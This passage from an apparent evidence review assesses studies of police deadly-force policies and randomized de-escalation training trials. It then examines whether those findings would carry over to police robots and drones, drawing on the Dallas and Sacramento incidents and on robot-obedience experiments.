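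Fyfe's tables record 139 deaths before the directive and 184 over the much longer period after it, so the weekly rate fell by 36 percent. If the deaths were independent, the 95 percent interval for that fall would be about 20 to 49 percent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something other than the directive could have caused the fall.

Fyfe's figures are evidence against falling crime as the explanation for the decline in police shootings. New York had 1,680 murders and non-negligent manslaughters in 1973 and 1,645 in 1975, both above the 1971 figure, and arrests for violent felonies rose by 30 percent between 1971 and 1975. The timing also fits the directive, since shootings rose until the middle of 1972 and fell afterwards. The decline can't be only a return to normal after an unusually bad year, because police had 448 shooting incidents in 1975, well below the 630 in 1971,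 before the peak.

Fyfe had no comparison city, however, and only 19 months of usable records from before the directive. That earlier period also included most of the attacks on police by the Black Liberation Army, a militant group, and fewer attacks would mean fewer shootouts regardless of the rules. Fyfe accepted that, because of influences like these, he could not credit the directive with the whole reduction.

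The reports also changed. After the ban on warning shots, Fyfe noticed a surge in accidental "shots in the air" by officers who said they had tripped on curbs while chasing someone. The board usually sent officers who fired by accident for retraining but recommended discipline for those who fired warning shots. Deaths are much harder to relabel, which is a good reason to give them more weight than officers' stated reasons for shooting.

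The police union had objected that the rules would endanger officers. Officer deaths in the line of duty fell from 16 in the 85 weeks before the directive to 14 in the 176 weeks after it. These numbers are small, and the decline in Black Liberation Army attacks may explain part of the difference, but they do not support the union's prediction. Fyfe reported in *Not-So-Trigger-Happy New York City Police Officers*, a December 1979 letter to The New York Times, that fatal police shootings had continued to decline, from 88 in 1971 to 39 in 1978.

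### Philadelphia drops its rules and restores them

Philadelphia's police unintentionally ran something closer to an experiment. They abolished their restrictive shooting policy in December 1974, when the police commissioner and Mayor Frank Rizzo argued that a new state law did not define which felonies counted as violent. A reform mayor took office after the 1979 election, and a new commissioner restored essentially the same policy in 1980. If the rules affect how often police shoot, shootings should have risen after the first change and fallen after the second.

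*Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force* (White, 2000) reports that police shootings rose by an average of 20 percent a year while there was no administrative policy on deadly force, and that fatal shootings fell by 67 percent in the year after the policy returned. This pattern is harder to attribute to another cause than a single drop would be, because that cause would have to reverse direction at about the same times as the policy.

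White's own analysis compares 1970–1978 with 1987–1992, counting only shootings in which someone was hit. The annual rate fell from 9.7 to 4.4 per 1,000 officers. White separated "elective" shootings, in which the person was unarmed, from shootings of people who attacked with a gun, a knife or another weapon. Elective shootings fell by 80 percent, and shootings of armed attackers fell by 40 percent.

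The comparison is weak. White calls its design one of the weakest quasi-experimental ones, and the data omit the eight years in which the policy came back. The first period also combines almost five years with the policy and four without it. Meanwhile, the city had changed its mayor and police commissioner. Under the previous commissioner, the Justice Department had found investigations of police shootings inadequate.

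Shootings of armed people can serve as a rough control for everything else that changed, because rules against shooting unarmed suspects should affect them less. If the 40 percent drop in those shootings reflects new leadership and other background changes, elective shootings still fell by about two-thirds relative to shootings of armed people. This estimate assumes the background changes affected both kinds of shooting equally, which may not be true.

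White (2001) returned to Philadelphia with more than two decades of monthly data and concluded, in *Controlling police decisions to use deadly force*, that a policy can reduce shootings, but only elective ones, and that a chief's personal philosophy can outweigh the written policy. The second finding matters to a buyer because a rule may have little effect if the people in charge do not enforce it, and a study of a city where they did will make the rule look more effective than it is elsewhere.

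### The Supreme Court's limit on shooting fleeing suspects

The largest test of a rule on police shootings came from a lawsuit. A Memphis officer shot and killed an unarmed teenager, Edward Garner, who was fleeing a burglary, and Garner's father sued. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if nothing less will stop the escape and the officer has good reason to think the suspect is a serious danger to someone's life or safety. Until then, more than 20 states let officers shoot any fleeing felony suspect, armed or not.

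*The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force* (Tennenbaum, 1994) examined 4,733 killings by police recorded in the FBI's monthly homicide reports from 1976 to 1988. It used an interrupted time series, which models the usual pattern of a monthly count and estimates how much the count shifts after an event. After the Garner decision, killings fell from 29.4 a month to 24.7, a reduction of 16 percent, or nearly 60 deaths a year.

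A general fall in violence would not easily explain the fall in police killings. Ordinary criminal homicides in the same reports barely changed, so police killings also fell as a share of all homicides. Police killings fell by 24 percent in states where the ruling overturned state law and by 13 percent in other states.

Tennenbaum thinks the 13 percent drop occurred because the ruling led departments everywhere to tighten their own rules, even in states whose laws were already acceptable. Memphis did this although its policy already met the Court's standard. Killings may instead have been falling for unrelated reasons. In that case, the states with acceptable laws serve as a comparison group, and the ruling reduced killings in the affected states by only about 12 percent.

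The reasons officers gave for the killings are less reliable than the totals. Killings of people recorded as attempting to flee fell by about half, from 2.1 a month to 1.0. That accounts for less than a fifth of the overall reduction, so either officers became more cautious in general or they began to describe the same events differently. Tennenbaum cites an earlier policy change in Memphis after which shootings "to apprehend" a suspect fell by 59 percent and shootings to "defend life" rose by 92 percent, but total shootings did not fall.

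The totals are also incomplete. Police departments chose whether to send these reports to the FBI, and federal counts have long missed many deaths that news-based databases find. Tennenbaum's check on ordinary homicides makes a general collapse in reporting unlikely, but it would not detect departments that reported murders as before and left out killings by their own officers.

A change in the law does not always change what officers do. Pennsylvania restricted police shootings by statute in 1973, and a federal court ordered changes to how Philadelphia handled complaints about force. White (2003), in *Examining the Impact of External Influences on Police Use of Deadly Force*, found no significant effect from the statute and little or none from the court order. The police department had responded to the statute by abolishing its own rules. This fits Tennenbaum's explanation that *Garner*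 worked mainly because departments rewrote their policies.

### Bans on a single act

Cities including Boston, Chicago and Denver have followed New York in banning police from firing at moving vehicles. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF, 2020) recommends the ban, with an exception for a driver who is using a vehicle to commit mass murder, and credits it with an immediate and sharp reduction in New York's police shootings. But New York introduced the ban on the same day as its other shooting restrictions and its review board, and Fyfe's data cannot separate their effects.

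A ban on shooting at vehicles could not alone have caused such a large drop in deaths today. By PERF's count, 64 of the 1,001 fatal police shootings in 2019 involved officers firing at vehicles. If every department had adopted the ban and every officer had obeyed it, fatal shootings would have fallen by about 6 percent at most. By the formula above, detecting a reduction that small would require about 3,700 deaths in the comparison group, or nearly three years of police killings nationwide.

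Kelsay, Silver and Butler studied 66 police departments between 2013 and 2019 and found that bans on shooting at moving vehicles had no significant effect on deaths, but their study was too small to detect one. The bans may still be sensible, since a bullet rarely stops a car and may leave it with no one in control.

Kelsay's group reported fewer deaths in departments that required de-escalation, made officers exhaust other options before shooting, required them to intervene against a colleague's excessive force, banned chokeholds or had thorough reporting rules. In *Action or Distraction*, a Duke University undergraduate thesis that summarizes their work, Chovatia (2025) looked at similar policies in 94 large cities after 2020. Cities that adopted chokehold bans, de-escalation requirements and reporting rules together had fewer police shootings afterwards, but the results for killings were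 mixed. Chovatia did not know when cities adopted each policy and used 2020 as the start date for all of them, which makes the estimates less precise.

These are the only results here that connect a duty to de-escalate with deaths, but the chokehold result is a reason to treat them with caution. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, beatings and asphyxiation, including neck restraints, caused about 0.6 percent of deaths involving police in 2025, so even a perfect ban on chokeholds could barely change the total. If departments with a ban really do have noticeably fewer deaths, most of the difference must come from something else, such as other reforms or a chief who punishes unnecessary force. The same could be true of departments that require de-escalation.

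### Reporting a pointed gun

Almost every police department requires a report when an officer fires a gun, and some also require one when an officer points a gun at someone without firing. *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) compared policies at more than 1,100 city and county departments, using 5,141 fatal police shootings from 2000 to 2015. The second requirement was the only policy it linked to significantly lower death rates.

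In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Jennings and Rubado estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died over those years if the ten departments with the highest death rates had required such reports. Forty deaths is fewer than three a year across the ten departments combined. They found no relationship between the requirement and the number of officers killed.

They also warned that they had not shown cause and effect. Their interviews suggested that the departments most committed to good practice chose this policy, and those departments may have had fewer shootings anyway. The policy data also come from a 2013 survey, while the deaths go back to 2000. If a department introduced the requirement in 2009, nine years of low death rates from before the change would therefore count in the policy's favor.

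Dallas police introduced the requirement on January 1, 2013, and Shjarback and colleagues (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document…*, compared the ten years before with the six years after. In an op-ed reprinted by Grits for Breakfast (2021), a Texas criminal justice blog, they reported that shootings had fallen from 15.3 to 13.0 a year. On its own, that difference could easily be due to chance. Their time-series analysis found a significant decline, but it began only in late 2015, almost three years after the rule took effect. By then, police departments across the country were under pressure to change after Michael Brown's death in Ferguson, and the analysis included no other city for comparison.

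Among shootings in which the person had a gun or the officer thought so, the share in which the officer fired because they mistook a phone or another object for a gun fell from 18 percent to 4 percent. Those percentages must be based on few cases, since Dallas had only about 78 police shootings of any kind in the later period. Shjarback's team could only speculate about the cause, but one of their suggestions is that officers who draw less readily take more time to see what the person is holding. Their op-ed also says that officer injuries declined slightly.

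### Body cameras, guns and hospitals

Because body cameras spread quickly after 2013, researchers could study deaths on a national scale. They compared more than 1,300 agencies that acquired cameras between 2013 and 2016 with agencies that had none and did not plan to buy any. Two of the three analyses found significantly fewer deaths at the agencies with cameras. The third, which matched similar agencies, found a reduction too small to distinguish from zero.

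The evidence that cameras reduce deaths is suggestive at best. Only about half of the agencies with cameras had fully deployed them by the 2016 survey, which could hide some of the effect. But agencies that buy cameras often change their policies and training at the same time, and the estimated effect of the cameras would include the effects of those changes. In one version of the analysis, deaths at agencies that later bought cameras seemed to be falling relative to deaths at other agencies before the cameras arrived.

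Comparisons between places also have to account for gun ownership and trauma care. *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force in the United States* cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin's findings that states where more people own guns have more fatal police shootings, and that there are fewer deaths where people have better access to trauma centers. A policy brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) found that strict gun laws were more consistently associated with lower police use of force than any other policy it considered. A city with few guns and a good trauma center may have fewer deaths than its neighbor whatever its police do. If such cities are also more likely to adopt reforms, the reforms will look more effective than they are.

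### Sending someone other than the police

Some cities send unarmed crisis teams, usually medics or mental health workers, to certain emergency calls in place of officers. Mapping Police Violence counted 260 people killed by police in 2025 who had shown symptoms of a mental or behavioral health problem. Of those deaths, 231 followed a call for service, such as a 911 call or a bystander flagging down an officer. If crisis teams had answered all of those calls and nobody had died, the national total of police killings would have been about 18 percent lower.

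The realistic figure is lower, because some of those people had weapons and a city might not send unarmed workers to them. The count may also miss some people, because reports on about 11 percent of all killings had too little information to judge the person's mental health.

A city would struggle to measure this effect from its own death count. At the national rate, a city of a million people averages less than one such death a year, so several years without any would prove very little. An evaluation would have to compare injuries, use of force and arrests on similar calls, and account for dispatchers sending the crisis team to the calmer ones.

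### Better designs or harder outcomes

Several training studies used random assignment, but they measured only force and injuries. The studies of rules counted deaths or shootings, but most of them compared one city or country with its own past while other things were changing too.

Rules against particular kinds of shooting have the most direct evidence of saving lives, and that evidence is strongest for shootings of people who were unarmed or running away. De-escalation training has better evidence that it can reduce force. A vendor who cites the Louisville trial to claim that a product will prevent deaths is going beyond what the trial measured.

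## Finding which parts of de-escalation work

A security drone's designers have to choose which police de-escalation techniques to build in, such as keeping back, talking through a loudspeaker, pausing before anyone acts, or offering a second explanation of what the camera shows. Police courses teach these techniques together. ICAT covers assessment, communication, safe positioning, dealing with people who want the police to shoot them, and intervening when a colleague is acting wrongly. The researchers in Louisville and Indianapolis did not observe what officers did differently on the street, so their results can't show which part of the course mattered.

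Of three other randomized trials, the one in Chicago tested how officers interpreted what they saw, and the ones in Tempe and Virginia Beach used body-camera footage to examine how officers behaved.

### Second explanations in Chicago

Sit-D, short for Situational Decision-making, teaches officers to question their first impression. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) argue that stress and time pressure lead officers to settle too quickly on one explanation. An officer who sees something glint in a shouting man's hand may assume it is a gun and draw a weapon, when it could be a phone.

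The course takes 16 hours, in four sessions usually several weeks apart. Officers first practice noticing and controlling their reactions, for example by doing breathing exercises while listening to difficult radio calls. They then learn to consider more than one explanation for what they see, more than one response, and the consequences of each response. In one exercise, they describe a scene as a camera would record it, reporting what a man does without assuming he means disrespect. They also work through about 12 scenarios in a simulator that projects life-size people onto a screen, then discuss what they missed. About 60 percent of the scenarios are threatening, so the course does not simply teach officers that most people are harmless.

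The researchers randomly assigned about half of 2,070 officers to Sit-D. The others took other training from the department, so the trial compares Sit-D with ordinary training rather than with no training.

About four months later, 1,696 of the officers took a set of tests. In one, they watched a video of a driver who jumps out of the car as soon as police stop it, and wrote down every explanation they could think of. Trained officers gave no more explanations than the others, but about 64 percent of them suggested that the driver might need help, compared with 58 percent of untrained officers.

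In another test, officers saw photographs of people who might have been committing a crime. They chose one interpretation, then listed the details that supported it and those that supported the alternative. Trained officers remembered more details against their choice than untrained officers did, and just as many in its favor. They studied the photographs for no longer than untrained officers and then chose slightly faster, though the researchers had expected them to take more time. The difference in choosing speed was on the edge of statistical significance. Dube and colleagues suggest that trained officers had already considered both possibilities before the question appeared. The course teaches officers to make the most of the time they have rather than to slow down.

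Officers also watched a video in which a man fires at someone, then drops the gun and raises his hands. After he surrendered, trained officers lowered their assessments of the threat and the justified level of force more than untrained officers did.

In the simulator, instructors who did not know which officers had taken Sit-D scored three scenarios. Trained officers gave more verbal directions than untrained officers and radioed dispatch more often. They were also more likely to shoot people who posed a deadly threat, but no more likely to shoot people who didn't. They did not take cover significantly more often. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since trained officers had used the simulator throughout the course, but the video and photograph tests were new to everyone.

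On the street, trained officers used non-lethal force about 29 times a month per 1,000 officers in the four months after training, 23 percent less than the rate of about 38 for untrained officers. The published standard error implies a 95 percent interval from a 47 percent reduction to no change. Discretionary arrests also fell by 23 percent, with a similar margin of error. These are arrests for offenses such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, where the officer's irritation may affect the decision. Overall activity, including traffic stops and recovered guns, did not fall.

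Over the full year after training, the estimated reduction in force shrank to 12 percent, so the effect probably fades without refreshers. Lethal force was too rare to compare, with only 20 incidents that year. Trained officers may have injured fewer people, according to officers' reports, but the numbers were small and people's own allegations of injury did not fall.

### Longer encounters and fewer injuries in Tempe

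Tempe's police spent 18 months designing their own course. They sent officers to 22 existing courses and asked the whole department to nominate its best de-escalators. Researchers then rode along with 14 of those nominated. The course was a ten-hour day with three hours on officers' own stress and wellbeing, three on listening and emotional intelligence, and a final part on tactics, including the use of time and distance. Five short refreshers followed at roll call. *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (White, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned squads to take the course in early 2020 or go without it.

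The researchers reviewed footage of every use-of-force incident in the six months before and the six months after the training. The average length of incidents involving trained officers rose from 58 minutes to about 73, while the average for untrained officers fell from 76 minutes to 61. The two groups had started 18 minutes apart, so some of the change may be regression to the mean. The figures also cover the whole time on scene, so they do not show whether the extra minutes came before or after officers used force.

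When trained officers used force, they were 58 percent less likely to injure the person. Total force did not differ significantly between the groups, so trained officers most likely used less harmful kinds of force. *Can De-escalation Training Reduce Use of Force and Injuries to Citizens* (Orosco, White and Watts, 2025) offers some support for this. In the trained specialty squads, which included the gang and bicycle units, strikes fell from 23 to 1 and takedowns from 72 to 27. But total force fell by 53 to 68 percent in both groups, probably because the pandemic reduced contact with the public, and only the drop in strikes is clearly larger than that. Taser use by trained patrol squads fell less than force overall, from 15 incidents to 8.

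Officers were injured in 6.7 percent of incidents in the trained group and 4.8 percent in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also sampled footage of ordinary encounters. Trained officers tried harder to build rapport, were more willing to hand over to a colleague, and sounded condescending less often. Among 282 residents interviewed by telephone, those who had dealt with trained officers gave significantly better ratings on 16 of 28 measures, including whether the officer listened and stayed calm.

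### Better talk in Virginia Beach

The Virginia Beach course, Basic Skills of Influence, focused on verbal skills. It was an 11-hour program from the training company Polis Solutions that combined interactive classes with online practice. Half the department's officers, chosen at random, took the course, and the rest waited until the following year.

*Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups using body-camera footage and force records. The footage came from calls about domestic violence and intoxicated people, according to City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* (2026). Trained officers tried to start conversations more often and repeated commands less. They also followed the trainers' advice to try to connect with people by talking about subjects such as hobbies and relationships. Coders rated them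 slightly more empathetic, though the difference was borderline. Use of force followed the same trend in both groups.

McLean and colleagues conclude that good communication is less closely linked to force than the designers of these courses assume. Justin Nix, one of the researchers, suggests in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that this is because force also depends on the threat, the other person's behavior and the kind of call, which an officer can't fully control by talking.

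The trial was too small to settle whether the training reduces force. By the calculation used earlier for deaths, researchers need about 350 uses of force in the untrained group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. Engel and Cherkauskas list 294 officers for this study, and that many officers would take more than two and a half years to reach 350 if they used force as often as Chicago's. The Virginia Beach trial is therefore good evidence that a course can change how officers talk, but only weak evidence that talking better doesn't change how often they use force.

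### What force reports leave out

Supervisors in Oklahoma City recorded some de-escalation in nearly 90 percent of force incidents and noted which techniques officers used. According to Engel and Cherkauskas, officers often talked from a safe position or contained the person, but seldom stepped back or moved to a new position. Those last two techniques were typically recorded as inappropriate in the circumstances.

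The Oklahoma City Police Department requires de-escalation in every use of force and reviews it separately from the force itself. Supervisors therefore have a reason to find some de-escalation in each case, because a report without any could reveal a breach of procedure. The 90 percent figure may partly reflect their knowledge of this rule.

The reports also leave out encounters that ended without force, so stepping back could be rare in them either because it usually works or because officers hardly ever try it. To find out which, a department would have to record what officers do in encounters that end peacefully too.

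### Judgment, time, talk or supervision

Courses might reduce force by improving officers' judgment, giving them more time, helping them talk to people, or making supervisors pay more attention to restraint. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by comparing the courses that worked with those that didn't, because the results also vary with the size of the study. All four studies with more than 1,000 officers found less force after training, but among the five smaller ones, only the comparison of Camden with other cities did. Some of the courses that appear to have failed may have had too few officers for a benefit to show.

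The trials also measured different things. Of the eight American studies, only those in Tempe and Virginia Beach checked in the field whether officers used what they had learned. Both found that officers did but used no less force overall, while the American studies that found less force did not check whether officers were using the training.

Better judgment has the most direct support. Only the Chicago trial found both a change in how officers interpret events and a fall in force. ICAT also teaches a decision-making model, and the English course let officers replay scenes, but Cincinnati's ICAT-based course made no measurable difference. The improvements in Chicago's video and photograph tests were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation or less (a standard deviation measures how much officers ordinarily differ from one another). Changes that small seem unlikely to cut force by nearly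 a quarter on their own, so either the true reduction is smaller or something else in the course helped. Sit-D also taught officers to manage stress, and nobody has tested that part separately.

More time could plausibly explain Tempe's lower injury rate, but that explanation does not fit Chicago, where trained officers made their choices slightly faster and took cover no more often. Research on crisis intervention training, which teaches officers about mental illness and how to respond to it, also suggests that time alone is not enough. Bennell, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities for Managing Potentially Volatile Police–Public Interactions*, summarize a meta-analysis of that training. It had a large effect on time spent with the person, 0.94 standard deviations, but an effect of only 0.10 on force. Each estimate came from three studies. Many of the underlying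 studies had weak methods, so these results cast doubt on the time explanation but do not refute it. Extra minutes may help only if officers use them to learn something, bring in help or let the person calm down.

Better communication has the weakest record of reducing force. The Virginia Beach trial found no reduction, and neither did the earlier trial in Fayetteville and Tucson, which tested another Polis course. Tempe's officers also communicated better but did not use less force overall. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Effective Is Police De-Escalation Training?*, Seth Watts, a co-author of the Tempe research, says that all these programs center on communication, whatever their philosophy. If so, communication cannot by itself explain why only some of them were followed by less force. It may still help in combination with something else, since Chicago's trained officers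 also communicated more in the simulator. Tempe residents also noticed that officers communicated better, and being treated with respect has value even when it does not prevent force.

Supervision is harder to assess because no de-escalation trial has varied it. The Council on Criminal Justice says training can reduce force when departments combine it with strong supervision and accountability. Cincinnati's results fit that view, since supervisors there reinforced the course less over time. In Indianapolis, however, force fell although few supervisors often reinforced the training. In the closest thing to a direct test, a study by Emily Owens and colleagues that Dube's team describes, supervisors asked officers to talk through their decisions in recent incidents. Six weeks later, those officers were less likely to make arrests. Supervision could explain this, but the result could equally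 support the judgment explanation, because the supervisors were asking officers to think about their decisions.

McLean's team suggests another possibility, that these courses reduce force only when they also reduce arrests. Arrests did fall in Louisville, though by less than force did. In Chicago, arrests of Black people fell by 11 percent, with no significant change for other groups. But in Avon and Somerset, arrests rose while force fell. Fewer discretionary arrests also cannot explain much of the fall in force in Chicago, because 80 percent of uses of force by untrained officers came in months when the officer involved made no such arrest.

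### ICAT without the practice scenarios

Practice scenarios seem neither necessary nor sufficient for de-escalation training to reduce police use of force. The standard ICAT course has eight hours of classroom work, including video case studies and group discussion, and four hours of practice scenarios. Use of force fell in Indianapolis, which left out the scenarios, but did not measurably change in Cincinnati, which included them.

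The scenarios may still be useful. The reduction was larger in Louisville, which kept them, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the scenarios account for the difference. Nobody has tested this by giving some officers in a city the full course and others only the classroom part.

The classroom hours may have been enough because they taught officers a way of thinking they could practice at work. Chicago's trainers relied on that practice when they left weeks between sessions and began the next one by asking how officers had used the material. Chicago's schedule is also some reason to doubt Engel and Cherkauskas's suggestion that Cincinnati diluted its course by spreading it out.

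Another possibility is that a compulsory course works mainly by showing officers that their chief wants them to use less force, which a lecture can do as well as a scenario. The Chicago results are some evidence against this, because the untrained officers worked for the same chiefs in the same districts and took other training instead of Sit-D. Still, officers who spend 16 hours on a subject may conclude that their department cares about it.

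### Ranking the components

The table ranks the components by the strength of the evidence that they reduce force or injuries.

| Rank | Component | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considering other explanations | 23% less non-lethal force in Chicago, with better judgment in tests | One trial, of a course that also taught stress control |
| 2 | Time, distance and cover | Longer encounters and a 58% lower chance of injury in Tempe | No reduction in total force, and no proof that the extra time prevented the injuries |
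| 3 | Supervision | Indianapolis officers with supportive supervisors reported using their skills more | Self-reports, with no trial that varied supervision |
| 4 | Better talk | Better communication in Virginia Beach and Tempe | No reduction in total force in either city |
| 5 | Withdrawing from the encounter | None | Force reports miss the cases where it worked |

Considering other explanations ranks first by a small margin, because Chicago's trial was much larger and measured a change in judgment as well as a fall in force. Supervision ranks above talk only because nobody has put talk to a comparable test, and a good trial could easily reverse their order. Withdrawing ranks last because it lacks evidence, though nobody has shown that it fails.

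No trial has isolated the effect of any of these components. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Standards for Law Enforcement De-escalation Training* (2026) sets certification requirements for courses, though this first version is still being piloted. Engel and Cherkauskas had warned in March that national standards could entrench methods nobody has shown to work.

To separate the effects of the components, researchers would have to teach one component to some officers and a different one to others, then compare their use of force. If officers used force as often as they do in Chicago, researchers would need about 2,900 officers in each group for a year to distinguish a component that cuts force by 20 percent from one that cuts it by 10 percent. Chicago's trial, the largest so far, had 2,070 officers in total.

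## Checking whether the findings carry over to robots and drones

The officers in these trials met people face to face. When police send a machine instead, no officer is within reach of a knife, the person hears a voice through a loudspeaker, and whoever decides whether to use force may be watching a screen in another building. The trials tested none of these changes. The evidence on machines comes from a few police incidents and from experiments in which robots ordered people to do tasks, usually dull ones.

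### A robot has no life to defend

An officer facing a man with a knife may shoot in self-defense or to protect someone else. If police send in a robot and the officer stays outside, self-defense is no longer a reason to shoot. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, point out that under American law a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself. A threat to the robot alone therefore doesn't justify hurting anyone.

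The best argument that de-escalation should carry over to machines, and perhaps even work better, is that a robot can stay in a room with an armed man, keep a camera on him and wait for a negotiator. If he smashes it, the department loses some money. In a standoff in Sacramento County, California, a man came out of his house with a rifle, went back in and shot down a drone, and deputies later detained him, according to CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*. If he had fired at a deputy, other deputies would have had grounds to fire back at once.

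The argument fails when the person can reach a hostage, a bystander or an officer standing behind the robot. It also depends on extra time leading to less force, which the trials in Tempe and Chicago did not establish. A robot can easily provide extra time, but someone still has to use that time to de-escalate.

### Dallas had a robot that could wait

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. Police cornered him in a college building and tried to negotiate, but he kept threatening to kill more officers. Rushing him would probably have led to more deaths. About five and a half hours after the attack began, police killed him with C-4 explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

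Because the robot was expendable, police could have left it in the corridor as a camera and loudspeaker, or used it to deliver a phone. Instead, they used it to place a bomb where no officer could have walked safely.

People disagree about whether police should have waited, and nobody can show how a longer standoff would have ended. The gunman was armed and had shown that he would kill, and the officers surrounding him were still at risk. But he was cornered, and police could watch him without sending anyone in.

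Dallas is an extreme case, and we can't infer from it how often police would use a robot this way, but it shows that using a machine with no life to defend doesn't automatically lead to less force. Because the machine is expendable, police can wait longer or attack more easily, and which they do depends on their rules and commanders.

### A drone takes a knife in Sacramento

A more encouraging case came on June 18, 2026, when Sacramento County deputies surrounded a house where a wanted parolee was hiding. Someone had reportedly seen him with a gun earlier, and he did not respond to negotiators, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. Deputies flew a drone inside and found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife. They taped a strong magnet to a drone, flew it within inches of his hand and pulled the knife away.

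Using the drone was much safer than sending officers into a cramped garage. It let deputies watch the man for as long as they liked, and they used that time to come up with a new approach.

Less encouragingly, deputies said the suspect seemed to be either playing dead or lying in wait, both of which assume he was hostile. He actually had an altered level of consciousness, but the drone team established this only after taking the knife, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). Bindman, in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*, describes him as apparently unconscious.

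Deputies then sent in a robot dog to clear debris, followed by a real police dog, which bit the man. The bite was minor, and the report of a gun gave deputies reason to be careful. But a dog bite is a use of force, and the man no longer had the knife and may have been unable to obey an order. The drone had removed much of the danger, and deputies could have kept watching him while they decided how to get him medical help.

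In this case, therefore, keeping a distance worked, but de-escalation only partly succeeded. The sheriff's office also chose to publicize the case in a video. Departments have less reason to release footage of a drone that made things worse, and many standoffs end peacefully without a drone, so we can't tell from a collection of such videos how much drones help.

### Force from a distance

An operator at a screen has little reason to be afraid, which should prevent some of the force that officers use out of fear. But distance may make it easier to hurt someone.

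The classic evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 65 percent of the volunteers gave the highest shock. That fell to 40 percent when he was in the same room, and to 30 percent when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate.

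Milgram's volunteers were not police, and nobody was threatening them. An operator with a good zoom lens may also see a person's face more clearly than an officer across the street. Milgram's results are still a reason to worry about arrangements like the one at Deltona High School, where the pilot will never meet the person on the screen.

Officers operating a robot remotely may use less force because they are less afraid, or more because they are farther from the person. The Dallas and Sacramento cases don't show which effect is stronger. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning officers in a simulator to face the same scenes either in person or through a robot's camera, then comparing how often they use force.

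Even if operators use less force in each encounter, police might use more in total, because drones make it easier to respond to calls they would once have left alone. Bindman reports that sheriff's drones in Yucaipa, California, responded to more than 100 calls in the first weeks of a program that began on May 28, 2026, and arrived before deputies on 71 percent of them. An evaluation that measures only force per call would miss any increase in the number of confrontations.

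### Backing off when the camera stays

Police can pull a drone back without anyone losing face. A drone can also help officers leave by tracking the person so they can make the arrest later in a calmer place.

Someone who watches officers drive away and then sees a drone overhead could reasonably conclude that the confrontation is still going on. If withdrawal works by reducing pressure on the person, the drone may put that pressure back. The training trials did not measure the effect of withdrawal by officers, so there is no result from human officers to carry over to drones.

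### Does rapport need a human speaker?

The case against applying the findings to robots and drones is strongest for verbal de-escalation. An officer who tells a frightened man that nobody wants to hurt him is making a promise, and the man can try to judge whether the officer means it and has the power to keep it. A synthetic voice cannot be sincere in the same way, and someone in despair may take it as proof that nobody thought he was worth talking to.

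This objection applies mainly to machines that generate their own speech. Police negotiators have long worked by telephone, and the deputies in Tulsa used their drone's loudspeaker in much the same way, so the man they were talking to was listening to a person. Rotor noise, a delay on the line or the sight of an aircraft overhead could still make that conversation harder.

Even a machine that spoke exactly like a good officer might not reduce the use of force much, since better communication by officers had no measurable effect on force in Virginia Beach.

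### Whether people obey robots

Much of the experimental evidence is about whether people obey. An officer trying to de-escalate also wants to calm the person down, and obedience doesn't show whether that has happened, because people can obey while terrified or calm down without obeying.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, asked volunteers at the University of Manitoba to rename computer files for 80 minutes and told them repeatedly that they could leave at any time. Whenever someone tried to quit, either a man in a lab coat or a 58-centimeter robot with a childlike voice urged them to continue, more firmly each time. Two of the researchers reported in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86 percent stayed to the end with the man in charge, compared with 46 percent with the robot. The groups were small, and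 the percentages fit 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13.

People argued with the robot, offered it compromises and tried to change its mind. They protested sooner and more often than people did with the human. Some thought the robot was broken and carried on anyway. A person in the next room was secretly controlling it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. So the experiment tested what people do when they believe they are dealing with an autonomous machine, and it doesn't show that a real one could carry on such an argument.

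*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reported two larger experiments that used a similar method. Volunteers practiced finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, and a "coach" urged them to keep going when they wanted to stop. Among 60 civilians, those with a human coach continued for an average of about 22 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for those with a robot. Among 91 Air Force Academy cadets, the averages were about 28 minutes with a human coach and 8 to 11 minutes with robots.

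Training in a chain of command did not seem to make the cadets more obedient to robots. A humanoid robot about six feet tall held the cadets no longer than a modified robot vacuum cleaner did. These results give buyers little reason to expect that a larger or more human-looking patrol robot will command more respect.

A robot guard did somewhat better in a field experiment by researchers in Sydney. They put a large two-armed robot in front of a building's exit and had it tell people to use another door 30 meters away. When the robot only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people (78 percent) obeyed. In a second version, the robot had no sign but spread its arms and rose up when people kept coming. People rated this version as more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60 percent) obeyed.

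The difference between the two versions could be due to chance or to the missing sign. The study also had no human guard for comparison. People had to take only a short walk to obey, while someone whom a robot orders to drop a knife has much more to lose.

### Robots that punish

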